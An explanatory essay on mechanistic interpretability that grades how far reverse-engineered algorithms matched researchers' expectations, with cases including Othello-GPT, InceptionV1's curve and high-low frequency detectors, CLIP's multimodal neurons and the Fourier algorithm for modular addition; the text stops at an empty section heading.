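# How often reverse-engineered network algorithms matched what researchers expected

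## Reverse-engineering a network, and what counts as having expected the result

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network may add numbers, play a board game or write prose by a procedure that its developers never specified and usually do not know. Reverse-engineering means working out that procedure from the network's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input. This is the work of mechanistic interpretability, and Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as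 pseudocode. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include researchers who extracted finite-state machines from small recurrent networks in the 1990s among the field's forerunners. Researchers have now worked out, fully or in part, the algorithms of several dozen networks, and for each one we can ask whether anyone expected the algorithm they found.

Sometimes nobody expected the algorithm that a network turned out to use. A small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) learned to use sines and cosines to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of that network, co-wrote the review.

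Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, had their main idea before they looked inside the network. They trained transformers on sequences from random processes they had defined themselves. They used an existing theory of prediction to work out what an ideal observer of such a sequence would have to track, and what geometric figure those quantities should form inside the network. In one case the figure was a fractal, and they then found a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional internal state that closely resembled it.

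The difference matters to anyone who studies a larger network by proposing a mechanism and testing it, because that method can only confirm mechanisms somebody has thought of. This is a mild restriction if networks mostly do what a specialist would guess, but if they are mostly like the clock-face adder, a researcher could test one plausible guess after another without ever finding the real procedure.

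### How a transformer computes

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols such as the moves of a game. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, the running total at each position to which every later component adds its output. Each layer adds to it twice. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a normalisation step for simplicity,

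$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. Since every step is an addition, the final stream equals the starting vectors plus the outputs of all the components, and a researcher can ask how much each one contributed to a prediction.

The attention part of a layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with another vector, called a key, at every position up to that point. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, then adds in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Heads therefore move information along the sequence. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function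 to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix.

A single neuron often stands for more than one thing. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as directions in its activations. If a direction represents "blue", projecting an activation onto it measures how strongly blue is present, and adding more of that direction should push the output towards blue things. Barez and colleagues regard this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A feature need not correspond to anything people have a word for, which is one reason to doubt that human guesses will cover what networks do.

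A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a well-known example, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, and a second head uses that information to continue a sequence that has appeared before.

### What the tools can prove

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into taking the network apart, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. The tools differ a good deal in what they contribute to testing.

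A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity out of a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the quantity, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) illustrates this with a small task. A network receives two strings of the letters a and b and must decide whether they begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first character in a random half of the strings, so the c had no bearing on the answer. Yet a probe could tell from the network's internal summary of a string whether the string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance.

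The same thing happened with English. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%. That was within two points of the accuracy for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy fell to the low 60s, but the past-tense networks still encoded tense about as well as the mixed-tense networks.

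Researchers can check whether a probe is computing a property itself rather than reading it from the network's activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 also training the probe on arbitrary labels and subtracting that score from its score on the real ones. Voita and Titov then measured how compactly a probe can describe the labels, which can separate cases with similar accuracy. In an example that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) repeats, accuracy was 97.5% on a real task and 91.9% on the same task with arbitrary labels, while the descriptions took 85 and 470 kilobits. Such controls make it more credible that the network encodes a quantity, but they do not show whether the network uses it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that being extractable from a network's activations is necessary but not sufficient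 for a property to be used.

To show that a network uses a component, a researcher has to intervene on it. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average. If performance drops, the behaviour depended on that component, at least under the conditions of the test. If performance doesn't change, the component may still matter, because later components can compensate for the loss. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) lists this among the shortcomings of such experiments.

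Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying an activation from the Italian run into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries something that distinguishes the two countries. The experiment cannot detect what the runs have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a successful patch does not prove a unique cause, and that an activation may still be relevant if its patch fails, since a second circuit may do the same job or the copied value may not fit its new context. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure of success or the way the input is corrupted could change the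 interpretation.

The purpose of a patching experiment also matters when judging whether researchers expected the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes exploratory patching, which replaces components one at a time to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which replaces many components together to check that a proposed circuit contains everything the task needs. Only confirmatory patching tests a mechanism that researchers already had in mind.

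Reading the weights directly is practical mainly in small networks. Its advantage is that the weights are the same for every input, whereas a patching result holds only for the inputs somebody tried. If a neuron has equal positive weights from two on-off features, and a threshold that only the two together can reach, it computes "both" on any test set. But researchers first have to know what the incoming directions mean, which usually takes another tool. A demanding way to check an explanation is to write replacement weights by hand, following the explanation, and see whether the network still works. Sharkey and colleagues cite an image classifier that passed this check for one family of neurons.

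Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, set out to measure how well an explanation accounts for a behaviour. In the letter task, if a certain activation registers only a string's first letter, as an explanation might propose, then its value on "abb" should be interchangeable with its value on "aab". Causal scrubbing makes every swap the explanation permits, throughout the network, and measures how much performance remains. A large drop means that the explanation left out something that matters. A good score is weaker evidence than it looks, because an explanation that treats every detail as important permits no swaps and passes automatically. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* judges the method by whether its score tracks the accuracy of the explanation. Geiger (2025) places scrubbing, patching and most of the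 other tools in one mathematical theory of causal abstraction, which tests an explanation by checking whether changing a variable in the proposed algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network.

Few explanations are complete. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

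The tools are also biased towards expected results. A common way to guess what a component does is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people may project their own concepts onto the network when they do this. They cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators read very different meanings into the same directions, depending on which dataset supplied the examples. They also say it is regrettably common for researchers to treat hypotheses as conclusions. An algorithm that appears to match expectations therefore needs at least as much causal evidence as a strange one, and probably more, since fewer people will think to check it.

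### Grading an expectation

Evidence that somebody expected a result comes in three grades. A registered expectation is a prediction that a researcher recorded before the analysis. A stated expectation is what researchers later said they had expected. A reconstructed expectation, the weakest grade, is an inference from the earlier literature about what a specialist would have expected, used when nobody said what they expected.

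Hindsight bias is the reason for this ranking. Fischhoff (1975) found that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome more likely, were largely unaware of the shift, and overestimated what they would have known without being told. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* covers hindsight about the results of scientific experiments, which is the closer parallel here. It lists one replication, a success with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

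When a researcher calls a mechanism obvious after seeing it, that is weak evidence that they would have guessed it, because of hindsight bias. Calling it surprising is stronger evidence that they didn't expect it, since hindsight bias pushes the other way, but only slightly stronger, because researchers know that surprise makes a paper more interesting.

Each case then gets one of four outcomes. It is matched if researchers foresaw the mechanism, partly matched if they foresaw its outline but not all of its parts, and unmatched if they did not foresee it. It is unresolved if the explanation of the mechanism is still incomplete or in dispute.

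Whether a result matched expectations can depend on the level of description. Suppose a network reports the larger of two numbers. The claim that it computes their difference is about quantities, and the claim that the difference lies along a single direction in its activations is about encoding. "Subtract, then check the sign" describes the procedure, and an account of which neurons subtract, through which weights, describes the implementation. If a prediction is right about one level and wrong about another, the case counts as partly matched. A level that the prediction doesn't cover is not counted against it. For example, the theory that Shai and colleagues used did not require the predicted geometric figure to appear in the last layer, and for one of their processes it emerged only when they combined the activations of all layers. They stated their expectation, and it matched for both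 quantities and encoding.

Whether the Othello-GPT result matched expectations depends on the level at which they are compared. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from random games of Othello, a board game in which a move can flip whole lines of the opponent's pieces. *Emergent world representations* (2022) reported that the network represents the state of the board and that this representation is non-linear. Linear probes for black, white and empty had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for probes with one hidden layer.

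Two specialists disagreed about the explanation for this. Chris Olah, who had led the early work on circuits, predicted that the non-linear probes were doing extra computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought the representation was truly non-linear. Nanda reports this disagreement in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He learned of it only after doing his own analysis, which had found linear directions for the contents of each square. These directions represented "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, whereas earlier probes had looked for black and white.

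Algebra explains why the earlier linear probes failed. Let $m$ be +1 if a square holds the mover's piece and −1 if it holds the opponent's, and let $p$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The piece's colour is the product $mp$, with +1 for black, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ equals that product. For a probe trained to find "black", the relevant direction therefore reverses sign at every move. When Nanda trained a linear probe on only odd or only even moves, it was nearly perfect. He could also reverse a square's coordinate along the direction and get moves that were legal on the altered board, though he had tried only selected examples and calls this the weakest part of the work. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) followed with a fuller account, with Wattenberg now a co-author of the linear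 result.

On encoding, the case is matched on a registered expectation, Olah's, though the evidence that it was registered is Nanda's second-hand account. Olah's prediction, as Nanda reports it, did not cover quantities, so that expectation has to be reconstructed from the original probes. Their designers set them to look for black, white and empty, which implies that they expected the network to track the colour of each piece. The network instead tracks whose piece it is, so the case is unmatched on quantities and partly matched overall.

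Nanda arrived at the player-relative version through a neuron in layer 5, not by thinking about the rules. The neuron responded to one arrangement of black and white pieces on odd moves and to the same arrangement with the colours swapped on even moves. He writes that in hindsight the player-relative version makes far more sense, because the network plays both sides and the rules are the same for each. Anyone reconstructing the expectation today could easily agree and mark the whole case as foreseeable.

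## Image classifiers: features and circuits found by inspecting neurons

Researchers who study image networks can borrow expectations from neuroscience. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published a study of the cat's visual cortex. The cells they called simple respond to stripes at one angle with the light and dark bands in one position, while those they called complex respond wherever the bands fall, as long as the angle is right. They proposed that a complex cell combines the outputs of several simple cells that respond to the same angle. The broader idea that later stages build complicated detectors from simpler ones inspired the design of convolutional networks (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*).

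Neuroscientists also found cells that respond to curves, and in 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported human cells that respond to one particular person. Bau Lab's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a cell in the hippocampus that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors.

The expectation about simple cells was confirmed early. When a network trains on natural photographs, its first layer learns Gabor filters, small striped patches that respond to edges at one angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls this widely accepted. The result counts as a match with a reconstructed expectation, but it is less impressive than it looks because the designers of these networks had taken ideas from the same neuroscience.

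What happens after the first layer was much less clear. Between 2018 and 2021 a team at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata studied InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. In a convolutional network like this one, a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. If $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the previous layer at position $x$, the next neuron computes

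$$z(x) = b + \sum_j \sum_{\Delta} w_j(\Delta)\, a_j(x+\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ runs over the positions in the grid and $b$ is a constant. A function called ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. Once a researcher knows what the earlier neurons respond to, the weights $w_j(\Delta)$ form a small picture of what the next neuron needs, and where.

### Curve detectors

In mid-2018 Olah noticed a family of neurons, each responding to curves at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of them in a layer called mixed3b. They write that they understood the basics at first glance. They guessed that understanding the neurons fully would take a week, but it took months.

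One test was feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even with an added term that rewarded variety. This is causal evidence about the input, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation. But it only covers extreme activations, and a neuron could behave differently at ordinary ones.

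To check one neuron's ordinary activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. Strong activations corresponded to curves. Weak activations, which are far more common, were less clear. The team weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output and found that curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. When they visualised which inputs had driven the neuron, they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Their explanation may well be right, but they reached it after seeing the mismatch, and the 55% comes from the blind labels.

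The team then drew its own stimuli, a method from visual neuroscience. Simple drawings of curves raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and fill made little difference. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially even to straight edges at the right angle. With drawings of angles, a neuron responded when either arm lined up with the tangent of its preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

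Finally, the researchers rotated photographs that made one neuron fire. Its response followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked at its preferred orientation, and as it fell, the response of the next neuron in the family rose. Together, these tuning curves covered the full circle, apart from two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. The team attributed the gaps partly to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations.

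The wiring matches this picture. The network combines edges and lines into small, crude curve detectors, then combines those into the cleaner ones in mixed3b. Olah and colleagues show the weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights lie along an arc, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. If the later neuron prefers a different orientation, the pattern of weights is rotated to match.

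The curve detectors are also the family of neurons that researchers rebuilt to test an explanation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set every weight of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had read off InceptionV1. The hand-made neurons responded approximately as the learned ones did to synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations, so the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves in roughly the way InceptionV1 does. It does not account for every learned weight, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many small ones.

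Nobody seems to have foreseen that the curve neurons would also respond a little more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues found this "combing" in many models and listed several possible causes, including the spokes of wheels and a shortcut in the wiring, but did not settle on one.

Olah and colleagues call curve detectors the kind of feature one might guess in advance, though they wrote that after finding them. Neuroscience supports their claim, as do hints of curve detectors in images from a 2013 network study. The case therefore counts as matched on quantities, based on a stated expectation and supported by a reconstructed one. It is easy to guess that curve detectors are assembled from edges, but the team says it expected the connections to be messy and found them orderly enough to read. Combing was also unforeseen,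 so the case is partly matched overall.

### High-low frequency detectors

The same team found another family of neurons that it had not expected at all. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the one with the ten curve detectors. Each responds when one side of its field of view has fine detail and the other has slowly varying shading. This happens where a hummingbird's head feathers meet a blurred background. It also happens within a single object, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen.

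The researchers tested these neurons much as they had tested the curve detectors, using feature visualisation, photographs and drawn patterns. They varied the orientation of the patterns and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

The researchers considered two ways a neuron like this could become oriented. It might combine earlier neurons that were already oriented, or it might place two unoriented detectors on opposite sides of its receptive field. The weights supported the second. These neurons all drew mainly on the same two groups of earlier neurons, one responding to high frequencies and the other to low, but arranged them differently. High-frequency inputs excite the neuron on one side of its field and inhibit it on the other, and low-frequency inputs do the reverse. Nobody had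 guessed the feature, but once it was known, the researchers could list plausible mechanisms, and one of them was right.

The detectors appear to help the network find the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. Eight of the twenty neurons in the next layer with the heaviest weights from these detectors help detect boundaries. Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in three other networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers.

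The researchers say they would not have expected this feature beforehand, so by their own account this case is unmatched. They add that it seems less unnatural in hindsight, since photographers use blur to set a subject apart.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested that networks might reveal features that biologists would later find in brains. Some neuroscientists had proposed high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate. Six years later, Ding and colleagues partly confirmed this. They recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake mice viewing 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the network to generate 20 images that should all excite the neuron strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. They then showed such images to the same mice.

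Many of the neurons had a receptive field with two parts. One part responded only to a fixed pattern, while the other responded to any crop of a certain texture. Images built from this description drew 86% of the response to the original generated images, compared with 31% for images that treated the whole field as texture. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, 77% had higher frequencies in the texture part than in the fixed part.

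As Ding and colleagues say, this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors, but the fixed part of a mouse neuron's field needs a particular pattern, whereas the low-frequency side of an InceptionV1 detector responds to low frequencies in general. They also tested boundaries directly only on the predictive model, not in the animals. In that test, 39% of neurons responded best to a boundary with a difference in frequency alone, 22% to one with a difference in orientation alone, and 38% to one with both. They also knew of the earlier work when they made the comparison, since their co-author Sophia Sanborn is thanked by Olah and colleagues for her advice on neuroscience. The finding makes high-low detectors look like a sensible solution for a visual system, but it doesn't change the grade, because nobody could have taken the expectation from biology in 2018.

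### Dog heads, and cars inside dog neurons

In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, there is less evidence and the findings are more surprising. Olah and colleagues describe a four-layer circuit that detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and later neurons combine the two to respond to a head facing either way. The researchers had expected to find dog neurons, since the training task requires the network to distinguish over a hundred breeds. They were somewhat surprised that training had produced such an organised circuit, because a network could get by with detecting a loose mix of eyes, fur and snout. The result therefore partly matched their stated expectation. Their account is based on reading the weights and looking at visualisations, and they had not yet tested it by editing the weights.

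InceptionV1's car circuit begins as one might expect, with a neuron that responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, and no neuron there detects cars as cleanly. The network also has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Visualising it shows cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars separately, with no visible common element.

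Olah and colleagues call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic and explain them by superposition. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. If cars and dogs seldom appear together, the network can store both in overlapping sets of neurons, and the two can still be separated later. The researchers call the way the network stores the car signal surprising. Neurons that respond to a single concept, like the Halle Berry neuron, would have suggested that each concept gets its own neurons, so the encoding did not match expectations.

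Superposition also changed the account of the curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined the network with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a much longer list. The curve detectors found in 2020 remained valid, but the method found others that the earlier list of single neurons had missed, which fill gaps in the family. It also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

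### The multimodal neurons of CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in its image encoder that respond to a subject in almost any form. The first was a Spider-Man neuron, which responds to photographs of the costumed hero, drawings of him, spiders and an image of the word "spider". Other neurons respond to emotions, regions of the world or artistic styles.

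The team studied a Donald Trump neuron by labelling about 650 images. Of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% had to do with Trump. The team also found, without having looked for it, that images about black and gay rights produced strongly negative activations. Only four of the labelled images were of this kind, so the researchers collected twenty more by web search, without looking at the activations first. These also produced negative activations, roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. The hypothesis had therefore passed a test on images other than those that suggested it, which most neuron descriptions from this period had not done.

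When the researchers put the word "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. This shows that written words affect the model's output, but not how much any one neuron contributes.

The published credits suggest that the team did not set out to find an equivalent of Quiroga's cells, which had been famous for fifteen years. According to the credits, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the Spider-Man neuron while looking at the images that excited it most, and Cammarata drew the connection to the brain. OpenAI's announcement said that the resemblance had surprised the researchers. Goh and colleagues say that the features seem natural in retrospect, because captions describe abstract topics and training pushes the image half of the model to capture them too. A specialist might have reasoned that way beforehand, but the researchers' stated surprise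 is better evidence of what they expected, so this case counts as a mismatch.

CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, and these neurons made it reasonable to guess that the model had a San Francisco neuron. The researchers looked for one and found none, and the city did not break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They suspected that the information was represented by a direction across many neurons or by some more complicated shape.

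Later work supports earlier doubts that single neurons are the right unit. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied a transformer version of CLIP and traced each neuron's effect through the later attention heads to the output. The neurons were highly selective, with significant effects for fewer than 2% of images, but a single neuron often corresponded to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

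### Picking neurons by hand

These networks have thousands of neurons, and the researchers wrote up the ones they could explain. With so many to choose from, some neurons and sets of weights will look meaningful by chance.

Olah and colleagues write that, after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believe the understandable ones are typical. They also argue that false claims about circuits are easy to refute, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The team sorted all the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into groups, and found high-low frequency detectors in the process. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts. They could make no sense of the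 remaining 6%.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the curve detectors, because ten neurons cover the full circle of orientations between them and researchers could rebuild them by hand. The evidence for the dog-head and car circuits is weaker because they have been tested far less. The CLIP sample helps, but the same people proposed the interpretations and judged whether the neurons were interpretable, and a neuron with a plausible label may have other uses that the label misses.

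The mix of expected and unexpected features in these studies depends on what the researchers wanted to demonstrate, as well as on what InceptionV1 had learned. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because they are a modest step beyond edge detectors, which were already widely accepted. Schubert and colleagues presented high-low frequency detectors as evidence that the same methods work on features people would not guess.

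## Modular addition: the Fourier algorithm and its variants

Image networks have so many neurons that researchers had to choose which ones to explain. Researchers have much less choice with networks that learn modular addition, because these networks are small, researchers can run them on every possible input, and an explanation has to cover the whole computation from the two numbers to the answer.

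The answer to $a + b$ modulo $P$ is the remainder after dividing the sum by $P$, so the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It computes a score (a logit) for each of the $P$ possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest score.

Researchers first looked inside these networks because they learn in an odd way. *Grokking* (2022) reported that a small network trained on part of a table of sums or similar operations can memorise that part while doing no better than chance on the rest. Long afterwards, its accuracy on the unseen entries sometimes climbs towards 100%. This late generalisation is called "grokking".

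Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. The network soon fitted its training pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to get the other pairs right.

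### How the network adds

The network starts by replacing each symbol with a vector, its embedding. For a whole number $k$, the frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle $w_k a$. Adding 1 to $a$ turns the point by $w_k$. After 113 steps the point has gone around the circle $k$ times and is back where it began, so the network needs no separate step to wrap around at 113.

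To add, the network has to turn the point for $a$ by the angle for $b$. It has coordinates rather than angles, so it uses two identities from trigonometry. With $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$ for the two angles, they are

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

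The attention and MLP layers compute these products. The final matrices then compare the result with every candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $\theta_c = w_k c$:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c.$$

Because $\cos\theta_c$ and $\sin\theta_c$ are constants, the network can store them in its weights, and this step is just multiplication by a matrix. The cosine on the left equals 1 only if $c$ is the right answer. The network does all this at several frequencies in parallel and adds up the results:

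$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Frequencies $k$ and $113-k$ give the same cosine, so there are 56 distinct nonzero frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A smaller example shows why it helps to use several. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the right answer is 1. At frequency 1 each step is 51.4°, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is the same direction as 51.4°, the position of 1. With modulus 7 there are three different frequencies, and they give each candidate these cosines:

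| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would score 1, and the wrong answers 0 and 2 would score 0.62. With modulus 113, a single frequency would give the right answer a score only 0.0015 higher than the nearest wrong answers. Five of the 56 frequencies leave a usable gap, although, unlike the full set in this example, they don't lower the scores of all the wrong answers equally.

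### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence. One is periodicity throughout the network. Attention scores, neuron activations and logits all rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. Only six frequencies have noticeable size in the embeddings, and later layers make significant use of five of them.

The weights also fit the algorithm. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's overall size. Along those directions, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explain 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. The sum of five cosines in the formula above explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

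For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency also explains over 85% of the variance. Each group of neurons that shares a frequency passes on only that frequency.

The most convincing evidence comes from interventions. When the researchers replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss (the training measure of error) rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits made performance much worse. Removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that they were mostly noise. Blocking the ten directions between the neurons and the logits raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

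Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that the analysis describes what enters and leaves the MLP layer, but not how the neurons turn one into the other.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track how it formed during training. They measured how well the network did with only its key frequencies, and how badly it did on the training pairs without them. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the Fourier algorithm gradually took over on those pairs, but performance on new pairs stayed poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised solution, and performance on new pairs suddenly improved, well after the Fourier algorithm had formed.

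*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) supports the idea that finding the right representation is the slow part. A network given Fourier embeddings from the start generalised perfectly as soon as it had memorised the training data, while one given embeddings from an OpenAI language model still grokked late.

### Did anyone expect it?

Nanda wrote that he had not predicted or understood the algorithm in advance and found it only by working backwards from the weights. This fits the paper's credits, according to which Tom Lieberum first noticed a "surprising periodicity" inside the network and Nanda then worked out what it was for.

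Yet the main idea had been in print for more than twenty years. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, considered arithmetic modulo 10 with operations such as +3 and −2. Their system represented numbers as vectors and operations as matrices. They explained that one could easily solve this by hand if one spaced the numbers evenly around a circle and made +3 a rotation of 108°. They then trained the system on 70 of the 90 possible facts, and it got all 90 right. It also put the numbers on a circle, but in a different order, with +1 as a turn of about −108° instead of 36°. In the terms used above, it found the same solution at frequency 3.

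Their system made this easier because a matrix can rotate a vector directly, while a transformer has to build the rotation out of attention and ReLUs. Their system also represented the second number as an operation rather than a point on the circle.

A more recent hint came from Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), who argued in *Towards Understanding Grokking* that generalisation comes from structured representations. Later researchers credit them with finding that the embeddings form a circle.

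A specialist in Fourier analysis on groups would have had good reason to guess that the network would use waves. In complex notation, the wave $\chi_k(a) = e^{iw_k a}$ satisfies $\chi_k(a+b) = \chi_k(a)\chi_k(b)$, so it turns addition modulo $P$ into ordinary multiplication. Such functions, called the characters of the group, are the standard tool for problems of this kind. It would have been harder to guess that the network would learn them without help, that it would keep only five frequencies, or that its layers would be able to do the multiplication. Another plausible guess was the method people use, which is to add the numbers normally and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more.

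The Fourier algorithm counts as unmatched because Nanda's stated expectation takes precedence over one reconstructed from the earlier literature, as with the multimodal neurons in CLIP. The earlier literature alone would make the case partly matched, since the circle was foreseeable but much of the procedure was not.

### Theories that came afterwards

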